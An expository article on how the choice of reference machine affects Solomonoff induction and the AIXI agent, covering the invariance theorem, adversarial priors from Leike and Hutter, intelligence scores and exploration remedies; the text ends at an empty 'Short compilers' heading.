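# Reference machines for universal agents: the candidates, the criteria, and why none has been accepted

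## What a reference machine does in a universal prior

Before any data arrive, a universal prior gives some probability to every pattern that a computer could produce, and more to simpler patterns. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in the 1960s as a general method of prediction. In 2000 Marcus Hutter built on it to define AIXI, an idealised agent that learns and acts in any computable surroundings. Both men measured the simplicity of a pattern by the length of the shortest program that produces it. But that length depends on the programming language, and a pattern that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Someone therefore has to choose the language in which program length is measured. The chosen machine or programming language is called the reference machine.

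### Programs, machines and lengths

A program, for present purposes, is a finite string of bits, and a machine is anything that turns such strings into outputs by a mechanical procedure. The usual model is the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical idealisation of a computer with unlimited memory. Write $U(p)$ for the output of machine $U$ on program $p$. The machine $U$ is universal if, for every other machine $V$, there is a string $e$ such that

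$$U(ep) = V(p) \quad \text{for every program } p,$$

where $ep$ means $e$ followed by $p$. A laptop that runs Python code through an interpreter is a familiar case: $e$ is the interpreter and $p$ is the Python program. There are infinitely many universal Turing machines (UTMs), because, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out, there are infinitely many ways to encode a machine as a string.

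Lengths can be turned into probabilities if the set of programs is prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The set {0, 10, 11} is prefix-free, but {0, 01} is not, since after a machine reads 0, nothing shows whether the program is over. In a prefix-free set the quantities $2^{-\text{length}}$ never add up to more than 1 (for {0, 10, 11} they are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4), so they can serve as probabilities.

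For data that keep coming, theorists use a monotone machine. It reads its program once, from left to right, and writes its output one symbol at a time without erasing any, and it may run forever. For example, a machine that writes every input bit twice is monotone. After reading 01 it has written 0011, and whatever it reads next can only add to that output.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length $\ell(p)$ of the shortest program that outputs it:

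$$K_U(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Rathmanner and Hutter compare one thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A short loop prints the 9s, but the random number has no description much shorter than itself, about 3,300 bits. The length of the shortest description depends on the reference machine $U$, although most papers leave out the subscript $U$.

### From lengths to probabilities

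Suppose somebody feeds a universal monotone machine with coin tosses instead of a written program. The Solomonoff prior $M_U(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$M_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$, and the sum runs over minimal programs, those that no longer produce $x$ if they lose their last bit. Each program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, the probability that it comes up. If only two minimal programs produced $x$, one of 3 bits and one of 5, then $M_U(x)$ would be 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32, most of it from the shorter one. The predicted probability that the next bit after $x$ is $b$ is $M_U(xb)/M_U(x)$.

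A second construction starts from whole hypotheses. Let $\nu$ range over all computable processes that might be generating the data, random ones included (strictly, over a slightly larger class whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). Let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that $\nu$ gives to $x$. The universal mixture is the weighted average

$$\xi_U(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K_U(\nu)}.$$

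The weights $w_\nu$ are the universal prior. The two constructions agree up to a constant factor, roughly because any random process is a mixture of deterministic ones.

A small example shows how the mixture learns. Suppose the hypothesis "always 1" takes 5 bits on the reference machine and "fair coin" takes 3, so their weights are 1/32 and 1/8, and "fair coin" starts with four times the weight. The data are 1111. "Fair coin" gives that sequence a probability of 1/16, so its weight falls to 1/128, while "always 1" keeps its 1/32 and now has four times the weight. Each further 1 doubles that ratio. If "always 1" had taken 20 bits on the reference machine, it would have needed seventeen 1s to match the weight of "fair coin".

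### Where the machine enters AIXI

AIXI runs for $m$ cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward $r_k$. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

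The equation is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program for a candidate environment. The machine $U$ runs $q$ on a list of actions and prints observations and rewards, and the last sum adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$ for every $q$ whose output matches the sequence under consideration. The observations and rewards before cycle $k$ have already happened, so any program that would have printed something else drops out. The agent learns only through this elimination, since the surviving programs keep their original weights.

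The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over what the environment might return, and each max takes the value of the best action at that step. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent will choose $a_{k+1}$ only after it has received $o_k$ and $r_k$, so its plan must allow a different action for each possible observation and reward. Hutter likens this pattern to minimax search in games. The arg max at the front returns the best action itself.

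$U$ appears only in the condition under the last sum, and $\ell(q)$ counts bits in the language of $U$. Everything to the left of that sum is ordinary decision theory and would be the same with any other prior. Suppose an agent in its last cycle has two buttons, and only two programs are consistent with its history. One is 9 bits long and gives reward 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The other is 11 bits long and gives the reverse. The left button scores $2^{-9}$ and the right scores $2^{-11}$, so the agent presses left. On a second machine the same two environments might take 14 bits and 11 bits, and the agent would then press right, even though its history and the rewards are the same.

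An agent's machine must also do more than a forecaster's. It must accept actions as a second input and return observations and rewards in time order. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call an environment chronological if its first $t-1$ percepts (pairs of observation and reward) do not depend on the action at time $t$ or any later action. For example, a monotone machine could have an extra one-way tape for actions. It would read $a_1$, write $o_1 r_1$, read $a_2$, write $o_2 r_2$, and so on. Because it never erases its output, a later action cannot change an earlier percept. Without this rule, a program could make today's rain depend on whether the agent takes an umbrella tomorrow, and the alternating order of the formula would make no sense.

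The usual claim that AIXI is optimal also depends on $U$, because it concerns expected reward under the universal prior that $U$ defines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that other agents may earn more in particular environments, but that none has a higher expected reward under this prior.

### The invariance theorem

The standard reassurance about all this is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

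$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The proof uses the fact that $U$ is universal, so some string $e$ makes it behave like $V$. Let $p$ be the shortest program for $x$ on $V$. Then $ep$ is a program for $x$ on $U$, of length $\ell(e) + K_V(x)$, and the shortest program for $x$ on $U$ cannot be longer than that. So the constant $c$ is at most $\ell(e)$, the length of the compiler, which does not depend on $x$. Swapping the two machines gives a bound in the other direction, with a compiler that may have a very different length. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, writes the constant as $K_U(V)$, the complexity of $V$ measured on $U$.

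For priors, the additive constant becomes a factor, so $M_U(x)$ and $M_V(x)$ stay within fixed multiples of each other, however long $x$ grows. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), a philosophical exchange that relies on Solomonoff's prior, calls this bound surprisingly strong and contrasts it with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. The biased coin is $1.02^n$ times as likely as the fair one to land heads $n$ times in a row, and this ratio grows without limit. Because the ratio between two universal priors stays bounded, the paper reports, theorists treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

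Prediction is where the reassurance works best. Suppose the data are a computable deterministic sequence $x_1 x_2 x_3 \ldots$ and count as the error at step $t$ the probability that the predictor failed to give to the true next bit. Then the errors over all time satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - M_U(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr) \le K_U(x_{1:\infty}) \ln 2,$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$ and $x_{1:\infty}$ is the whole sequence. The reason is that the program for the sequence alone contributes $2^{-K}$ to the prior, so the product of all the conditional probabilities can never fall below $2^{-K}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and $1 - a \le -\ln a$ does the rest. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the bound in nearly the same form, $k \ln 2$ plus a constant for a sequence with a self-delimiting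 description of $k$ bits. Solomonoff's own theorem covers random sequences as well, with squared errors in place of plain ones.

The total error for a sequence with a 1,000-bit program is at most 693. If a different machine needs a 300-bit compiler to run that program, the bound rises to 901. The compiler adds this 208 only once, whatever the complexity of the sequence, and the predictor still converges on the truth.

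### What the constant can hide

The same 300 bits allow the prior weights that two machines give to the same environment to differ by a factor of $2^{300}$, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, even though 300 bits is under 38 bytes, less than a line of code.

The amount of evidence needed to undo that depends on how sharply the rival hypotheses disagree. If the true environment predicts each bit with certainty and the favoured rival gives it a probability of one half, every bit halves the rival's weight relative to the truth, and 300 bits of data close the gap. If the truth is a coin with a 51 per cent chance of heads and the favoured rival is a fair coin, an average toss carries about 0.0003 bits of evidence, and closing the gap takes roughly a million tosses. If two hypotheses agree about everything the agent ever observes, no amount of data will close the gap.

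The constant hardly matters for long streams. Rathmanner and Hutter use the example of an image with a complexity of about a million bits, and a 300-bit handicap is negligible by comparison. But Müller notes that work in artificial intelligence and physics often deals with short strings, where the constant can outweigh everything else. Leike and Hutter make a related point about the error bound, which guarantees nothing about the first $m$ predictions if the shortest program for the sequence has more than $m$ bits.

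Nor does the constant always stay additive. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors that only approximate the ideal mixture, as a trained neural network would. Suppose training under machine $U$ leaves a gap of $\eta$ bits between the network and the mixture (the gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra cost of encoding data with the wrong probabilities). Test the network on environments drawn from the prior of a second machine, where program lengths differ by at most $c$. Li and Teng bound the average extra error by a quantity of order

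$$c + 4^c \eta.$$

The base is 4 because the raw weights can differ by a factor of $2^c$ and rescaling each prior to sum to one can contribute another factor of $2^c$. The first term is the same one-time penalty as before. The second multiplies the training error, so with $c = 300$ the guarantee is empty unless $\eta$ is about $2^{-600}$ or smaller. Real networks may do far better than this upper bound. But the exponential is not just an artifact of the proof, because for a single machine, Li and Teng exhibit infinitely many environments $\mu$ in which a predictor within $\eta$ of the ideal can accumulate an error of order $\eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$.

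Something similar happens when only part of a sequence follows a rule, for instance when every second bit repeats the one before and the rest are incomputable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some rules of this kind the total error on the predictable bits has no finite bound. The sum of the squared errors is bounded, but the bound is exponential in the length of the program for the rule. A longer compiler lengthens that program, so it multiplies the bound instead of adding to it as it would if the bound were linear in program length.

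Three hundred bits was in any case a modest figure. Müller gives an example in which the constant is about a million. Start with a universal machine that anyone would accept as simple, $U_{\text{nice}}$. Toss a coin a million times and write the result down as a string $s$. Almost certainly $U_{\text{nice}}$ has no short program for $s$, so it gives $s$ a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Now define a second machine:

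$$U_{\text{bad}}(0) = s, \qquad U_{\text{bad}}(1y) = U_{\text{nice}}(y),$$

with no output for anything else. This machine is universal, because putting a 1 in front of any program for $U_{\text{nice}}$ makes it run. It also prints $s$ from a program of one bit, and therefore gives $s$ a probability above one half.

The invariance theorem holds for this pair. The compiler from $U_{\text{nice}}$ to $U_{\text{bad}}$ is the single bit 1. The compiler in the other direction has to contain $s$, which accounts for the million bits. For every string except $s$, complexity on $U_{\text{bad}}$ is exactly one bit higher than on $U_{\text{nice}}$, so someone who tested $U_{\text{bad}}$ on ordinary examples would find nothing odd.

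This would do little harm to a forecaster. A sequence predictor built the same way begins by predicting $s$. The first bit of data that departs from $s$ eliminates the offending program, and from then on the predictor's forecasts match those of $U_{\text{nice}}$, so it makes at most one extra mistake. An agent lacks this protection because its actions determine which data it sees, and Leike and Hutter show that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

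The same trick works for any string, since Rathmanner and Hutter note that some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1, however complex it is. Leike and Hutter prove a more general version for mixtures. If $\xi$ is a universal mixture with computably approximable weights and $\rho$ is any environment in the class, then $q\xi + (1-q)\rho$ is also a universal mixture for every rational $q$ with $0 < q \le 1$. A mixture can therefore be universal even when $q$ is one in a billion and nearly all the initial belief is on a single hypothesis that someone has chosen.

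Müller says, as most people would, that $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ is a better answer than one half for the probability of a particular sequence of a million coin tosses. But $U_{\text{bad}}$ and $U_{\text{nice}}$ both satisfy the definition of universality, so no theorem that holds for every universal machine can distinguish them. Ruling out $U_{\text{bad}}$ therefore requires a further condition on the machine.

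## How a badly chosen machine misdirects an agent

Later observations correct a forecaster's errors, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes there is a pit behind a door, it will leave the door shut and may never observe anything that corrects the belief. Leike and Hutter use this difference to construct universal machines that make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly even though it reasons correctly from its prior.

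### What an agent learns from its own actions

In their setting every reward lies between 0 and 1, and a discount $\gamma_k$ makes distant rewards count for less. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ of $t-1$ cycles, is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the most that the agent could still collect:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k\Bigr], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k.$$

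A value of 0 means no reward ever again, and a value of 1 means full reward forever. AIXI always takes an action with the highest value in its universal mixture $\xi$.

One favourable result holds on every universal machine. While an agent follows a policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, its estimate of what $\pi$ is worth becomes correct:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h) - V_\mu^\pi(h) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability one.}$$

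This is on-policy convergence, and it holds because the mixture predicts what the agent observes well. It does not extend to policies the agent never tries. Someone who eats at the same restaurant every night learns how good it is, but may never correct a mistaken belief about the one next door.

### The indifference prior

Suppose that the agent has a finite lifetime, so that only its first $m$ rewards count, and that it has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary universal machine $U$ and define a second one:

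$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \text{ XOR } s_{1:t}).$$

XORing a bit with 1 reverses it, and XORing it with 0 leaves it unchanged. So $U'$ treats the first $m$ bits of its program as a mask, reverses the agent's $k$-th action if the $k$-th bit of the mask is 1, and passes the result to the rest of the program, $p$, which runs as it would on $U$. After step $m$, the actions pass through unchanged. $U'$ is universal because, with a mask of $m$ zeros, it can run any program as $U$ would.

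With a lifetime of one step the effect is easy to see. Let $p$ be a program that pays 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0. On $U'$ the program $0p$ does the same, while $1p$ pays for action 0 instead. The two programs have the same length and therefore the same weight, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. For longer lifetimes, write $e_{1:m}$ for the first $m$ percepts and add up the programs that produce them:

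$$\xi'(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{s_{1:m}}\; \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\, a_{1:m} \text{ XOR } s_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}*} 2^{-m-\ell(p)} = \sum_{s_{1:m}}\; \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\, s_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}*} 2^{-m-\ell(p)}.$$

The second equality holds because, as $s$ runs through all $2^m$ masks, $a \text{ XOR } s$ also runs through all of them, in a different order. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the actions, so every course of action has the same expected reward. Every policy is therefore optimal, and what AIXI does depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The same proof works for more than two actions if modular addition replaces XOR.

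Experience does not help the agent either. Suppose action 1 has earned a reward at each of the first fifty steps and action 0 never has. The mask bit for step 51 is independent of the earlier ones, so for every program that produces this history and then rewards action 1, another of equal length produces the same history and then rewards action 0. The one-time pad in cryptography works on the same principle, hiding a message completely by combining each of its bits with a fresh random bit.

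$U'$ also has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, because the mask needs a fresh bit for every action in the agent's life. A repeated ten-bit mask would fail because the agent could work it out from its early rewards. Leike and Hutter consider $U'$ unnatural because it lacks short programs. The mask covers only $m$ steps, so if the agent lives longer on the same machine, its later actions matter again.

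### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction needs no finite lifetime, and it makes AIXI obey a policy that somebody has picked in advance. Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, for example "always press the left button". Define an environment $\nu$ that returns percepts with the same probabilities as the universal mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. At the first departure from $\pi$ the reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever, a condition that the paper calls hell. Now mix the two:

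$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

For any small positive $\varepsilon$, $\xi'$ is a universal mixture by the mixing result of the previous section (its weights may add up to less than one).

While the agent follows $\pi$, the environments $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of $\nu$ after the history $h$:

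$$w_\nu(h) = \frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The history cancels out, so even a billion steps of experience do not change the weight of $\nu$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that weight is $1/1.01$, or about 0.990, and the remaining 0.0099 is the weight of $\xi$.

If the agent obeys $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture agree about what will happen, and obedience is worth at least $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. If it disobeys, $\nu$ contributes nothing and $\xi$ contributes at most 1:

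$$\text{value of disobeying} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

So whenever $V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$, obedience is the only optimal action. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, disobeying is worth at most 0.0099. An agent that expects a reward of 0.02 from the left button will keep pressing it, even if the right button would in fact give full reward for ever. Pressing the right button once and then receiving any reward above zero would refute $\nu$ at once. But the agent believes it has a 99 per cent chance of losing all future reward if it tries this, so it is right not to try, given its beliefs.

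The agent may deviate from $\pi$ once it expects $\pi$ to earn $\varepsilon$ or less, since it then has little to lose. But $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy and any margin, there is a universal mixture whose AIXI earns within that margin of the policy in every environment, computable or not. Their argument picks a step $k$ so late that rewards after it hardly count. Only finitely many histories lead up to that step, and $\pi$ has a positive expected value after each of them, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps the agent following $\pi$ until then. If the agent lives for only $m$ steps, $\pi$ does not even have to be computable, because its choices fit in a finite table. Any deterministic policy is then what AIXI would follow on some universal machine.

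McQueen and Müller restrict their theory of prediction to statements that hold on every universal machine, and a theory of prediction can still contain many of these. Under the same restriction, we could say nothing about how AIXI acts over a finite lifetime.

Some of the resulting behaviour is incompetent. In a task where the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a policy $\pi$ that gets every third bit right earns a third of the possible reward. This is well above $\varepsilon$, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than an agent that tossed a coin would. Facing a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any one that pays more than nothing on average.

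Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does succeed in the prediction task if its horizon is a single step. They attribute this to hedonism, since threats about the future cannot deter an agent that cares only about the next reward. The inequality suggests how this works. With a one-step horizon, obedience is worth only the next reward, which is close to zero when the data show that $\pi$ is about to name the wrong bit. The condition $V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$ then fails, and the agent has a reason to try the other bit.

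The trick also works without the huge class of environments that AIXI considers, which contains the mixture $\xi$ itself. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives every environment a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows $\pi$ and turns into hell when it stops. He then moves a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's weight to its twin. Deviating from $\pi$ is then worth at most $\varepsilon$, and the rest of the argument still holds. The problem can therefore affect any Bayesian agent whose prior includes situations from which it cannot recover.

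A dogmatic prior need not mislead an agent permanently if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and no action permanently cuts the agent off from any other state. A Bayesian agent whose prior covers only such processes learns to act optimally, provided it looks further and further ahead as it ages. Leike stresses this condition because, with a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still lock the agent in. A hell that lasts longer than the agent looks ahead is as bad for it as an eternal one. The result does not apply to AIXI, because its prior covers every computable environment, including those with traps.

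Nobody would write down the mixture $\xi'$ by accident, and an everyday programming language probably does not contain anything like it, though Leike and Hutter prove nothing either way about such languages. Recent work still treats the bad cases as a hazard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a study of agents that learn alongside other agents, gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of a universal prior under which AIXI never comes to act optimally.

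*From AGI to ASI* takes a more favourable view of the universal prior, calling it "not an arbitrary choice" because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. But those principles do not determine which machine to use, and the indifference prior follows the same rule with $U'$ as the machine. The paper also notes that AIXI explores while it expects exploration to be useful and stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. Under the dogmatic prior above, however, AIXI is already 99 per cent certain of a falsehood when it takes its first action.

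### The Gödel prior

No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, and Leike's thesis contains a third bad prior for it. AIXItl uses programs that output an action and an estimate $v_k$ of their policy's value in each cycle $k$. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for ones showing that a program's estimate never exceeds the policy's actual value. It keeps the programs of at most $l$ bits that pass, runs each for at most $t$ computation steps per cycle, and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

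Let $q$ be a program that lists the consequences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and halts if it finds a contradiction. Leike defines a machine $U'$ that at step $k$ first runs $q$ for $k$ steps. If $q$ has halted, $U'$ outputs a promised value of 2. Otherwise it does what $U$ does. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, $q$ never halts, so $U$ and $U'$ give the same output on every input.

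Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that $q$ runs for ever. It can prove that if $q$ halts, every program will report a value of 2, above the maximum of 1. A proof that even one program never overstates its value would therefore also prove that $q$ never halts. Since there is no such proof, AIXItl never verifies any program, whatever its limits on time, program length and proof length, and it has no action to take.

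Programs have the same lengths on $U'$ as on $U$, and AIXI itself would behave identically on both. The problem arises because AIXItl has to reason about the machine's description, which is all that differs. Leike regards AIXItl as needlessly complicated and prefers to approximate AIXI directly, with a procedure that improves its answer for as long as it runs. That procedure needs no proofs, so the Gödel prior cannot affect it. The other two priors still can, because they change the behaviour of AIXI, which the procedure approximates.

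### Intelligence scores that depend on the machine

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi,$$

where the values are those before the first action. The score of a policy is thus its expected reward under the universal mixture. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, since the class contains an environment that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, so long as the agent and the test use the same reference machine.

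In a corollary headed "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score close to the minimum when its prior is based on a different machine from the one used to score it. The lowest-scoring agent minimises expected reward. No program computes that agent exactly, but a table of its first $k$ actions is computable, and the table's score approaches the minimum as $k$ grows. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow this table, which brings its score within any chosen margin of the minimum.

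It is just as easy to leave AIXI unchanged and bias the test against it. Suppose that AIXI, on its own machine, begins by pressing left. The test can then give a weight of 0.99 to an environment whose reward is 0 forever if the agent's first move is left and 1 forever otherwise, and the remaining 0.01 to the ordinary mixture. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, every deterministic policy scores either at most 0.001 or at least 0.999, depending only on its first move.

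On a suitably chosen universal machine, any computable policy $\pi$ can get nearly the maximum intelligence score. Under the dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI behaves almost exactly like $\pi$, and AIXI has the maximum score under its own prior, so $\pi$ comes within any chosen margin of that maximum. Leike and Hutter's example is the policy of doing nothing, which on some universal machine scores about as high as any agent can. A practical test based on this score would first have to fix a machine.

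These results make the usual argument for AIXI circular, because the score alone gives no reason to prefer the machine on which AIXI comes first. The score could still be used to compare agents if people agreed on a sensible machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, published eleven years later, still presents AIXI's optimality as the basis for the Legg-Hutter score.

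### Why Pareto optimality does not help

Pareto optimality seems to avoid the problem of a badly chosen machine, because it does not involve weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior.

Every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of computable environments, meaning that no rival does at least as well in all of them and better in some. If a rival does better than a policy $\pi$ in some environment, there must be a history at which the two first act differently. We can construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the same action as $\pi$, and 0 forever if it does not. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in this environment. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program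 has to store only one finite history and one action. For example, if $\pi$ always presses left and the rival first presses right at step five, the rival does worse in an environment where pressing left at step five earns reward 1 forever and pressing right earns 0 forever.

Leike's thesis extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random. Its environments have only finitely many states, so the result also holds for a far smaller class of environments than AIXI's. In any class that contains such an environment for every policy, Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

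### Exploration as a remedy

The bad priors mislead the agent because it never tests its beliefs, so one response is to make it explore. A better machine would not be enough to ensure that it does. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments whatever universal prior it uses.

Orseau's proof, as Leike presents it, starts from a world with two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1/2 immediately. The second begins a detour without any reward, which at time $t$ is so long that starting it is worth at most $1/t$. If AIXI took the detour infinitely often, on-policy convergence would push its estimate of its own value at those moments towards zero. But AIXI always keeps some weight $w$ on the true environment, where the first button is worth 1/2, so its estimate cannot fall below $w/2$. This contradiction means that after some time AIXI never takes the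 detour again. A second world is identical until then, but afterwards the detour leads to full reward for ever. AIXI cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it keeps pressing the first button, and its value stays 1/2 below the best achievable. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, from 2013, explores on purpose. It normally acts like AIXI. But when it expects to learn more than a certain amount, it spends a whole effective horizon (the stretch of future that still carries appreciable weight) on gathering information. Its shortfall from the best achievable value, averaged over time, goes to zero:

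$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(V_\mu^*(h_k) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_k)\bigr) \to 0.$$

Here $h_k$ is the history before step $k$ and $V_\mu^*$ is the value of the best policy from that point on. The guarantee holds on every universal machine if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. To achieve it, as Leike and Hutter point out, BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it predicts will very likely be extremely harmful or dangerous.

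Thompson sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* names as a remedy, explores less deliberately. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were the true one for a whole effective horizon, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, roughly one draw in a hundred comes from the part of the mixture without the threat, so the agent will eventually disobey. Any reward it receives afterwards refutes the threat. Leike proves, without any condition on the horizon, that this agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class.

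Thompson sampling can lose much more than a Bayesian agent because it explores more. Leike describes $n+1$ slot machines. The first always pays $1-\varepsilon$, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent stays with the first machine, and over $n$ plays it loses $\varepsilon n$ compared with always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries half of the others on average before it finds the best one, and loses about $n/2$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the Bayesian agent loses 1 and Thompson sampling loses about 500.

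In a more recent proposal, *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) use plain random exploration. Their agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment. It predicts its own future reward for each available action and takes the action with the best prediction, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random instead. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's shortfall eventually stays below any tolerance chosen in advance. No deterministic policy, AIXI included, can achieve this for tolerances under 1/4. They obtain a similar guarantee by adding random actions to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning it.

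The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's predictor must give some positive weight, however small, to the true distribution of its future rewards. A badly chosen machine could therefore delay AIQI's convergence but could not prevent it. AIXI lacks this protection. The delay may be enormous. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the theorem requires that at most one action in 10,000 be random. With two available actions, the proof then applies only when the predictor's error is smaller than the probability that random exploration would produce one particular run of about 390 actions. Convergence may come much sooner in practice, but Kim and Lee give no bound on the time.

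A more serious weakness of all three remedies is the standard they meet. The shortfall compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation. An agent that has walked into hell can earn nothing whatever it does, so its shortfall is zero and it counts as optimal. And to become optimal in every environment, an agent has to enter every trap, since any of them might hide a reward. Leike states the dilemma in a form he credits to Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." But Leike also shows that if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discount meets mild conditions, the total reward lost through exploration grows more slowly than time.

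Exploration may not help at all if an agent cannot recover from its mistakes. Leike's thesis describes two environments, each with two buttons. In one, the left button leads to reward 1 forever and the right button to reward 0 forever, and in the other the buttons are swapped. The first press fixes all later rewards, and the agent can observe nothing beforehand to guide its choice. If these two environments are the only candidates, the reference machine alone determines which button AIXI presses, as in the two-button example of the previous section.

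## Criteria proposed for a good reference machine

Leike and Hutter write that the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors should count as unnatural, and ask what else we should want from a universal machine. The literature contains several answers, most of them informal. Three bad machines from the earlier sections provide a test, since a good criterion would exclude all of them and still admit a usable machine. Müller's $U_{\text{bad}}$ prints a million random bits from a one-bit program, the indifference machine scrambles the agent's actions with a mask, and the dogmatic machine makes the agent expect zero reward forever if it departs from a chosen policy.

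### No built-in data

Rathmanner and Hutter call a machine natural if it has no extreme biases, meaning that it does not make arbitrary and intuitively complex strings look simple. They compare a machine with such a bias to a computer with a long arbitrary number wired into its hardware. A programming language could have the same bias if its variable j already held a long complex string, because "print j" would then be a complete program for that string. Rathmanner and Hutter avoid this by measuring a program's length after translation into assembly language, the low-level instructions of the processor. The translated program has to contain the whole string, so it is no longer short.

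This excludes $U_{\text{bad}}$. The other two machines pass because they add a rule to an ordinary machine, not a store of data. A vocabulary can also be biased without containing any long constant. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, lists the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the colour "grue", which means green until the year 2020 and blue thereafter. In a language with this word, "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" is in English. A speaker who has "grue" and its opposite "bleen" but not "green" needs a longer sentence to state the hypothesis we find simple.

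Every machine favors some outputs over others. There are at most $2^n$ programs of $n$ bits, so only some outputs can have short programs. The requirement is therefore about which outputs should have them. Rathmanner and Hutter think people can judge this reasonably well, but they would prefer a formal criterion.

### Short compilers

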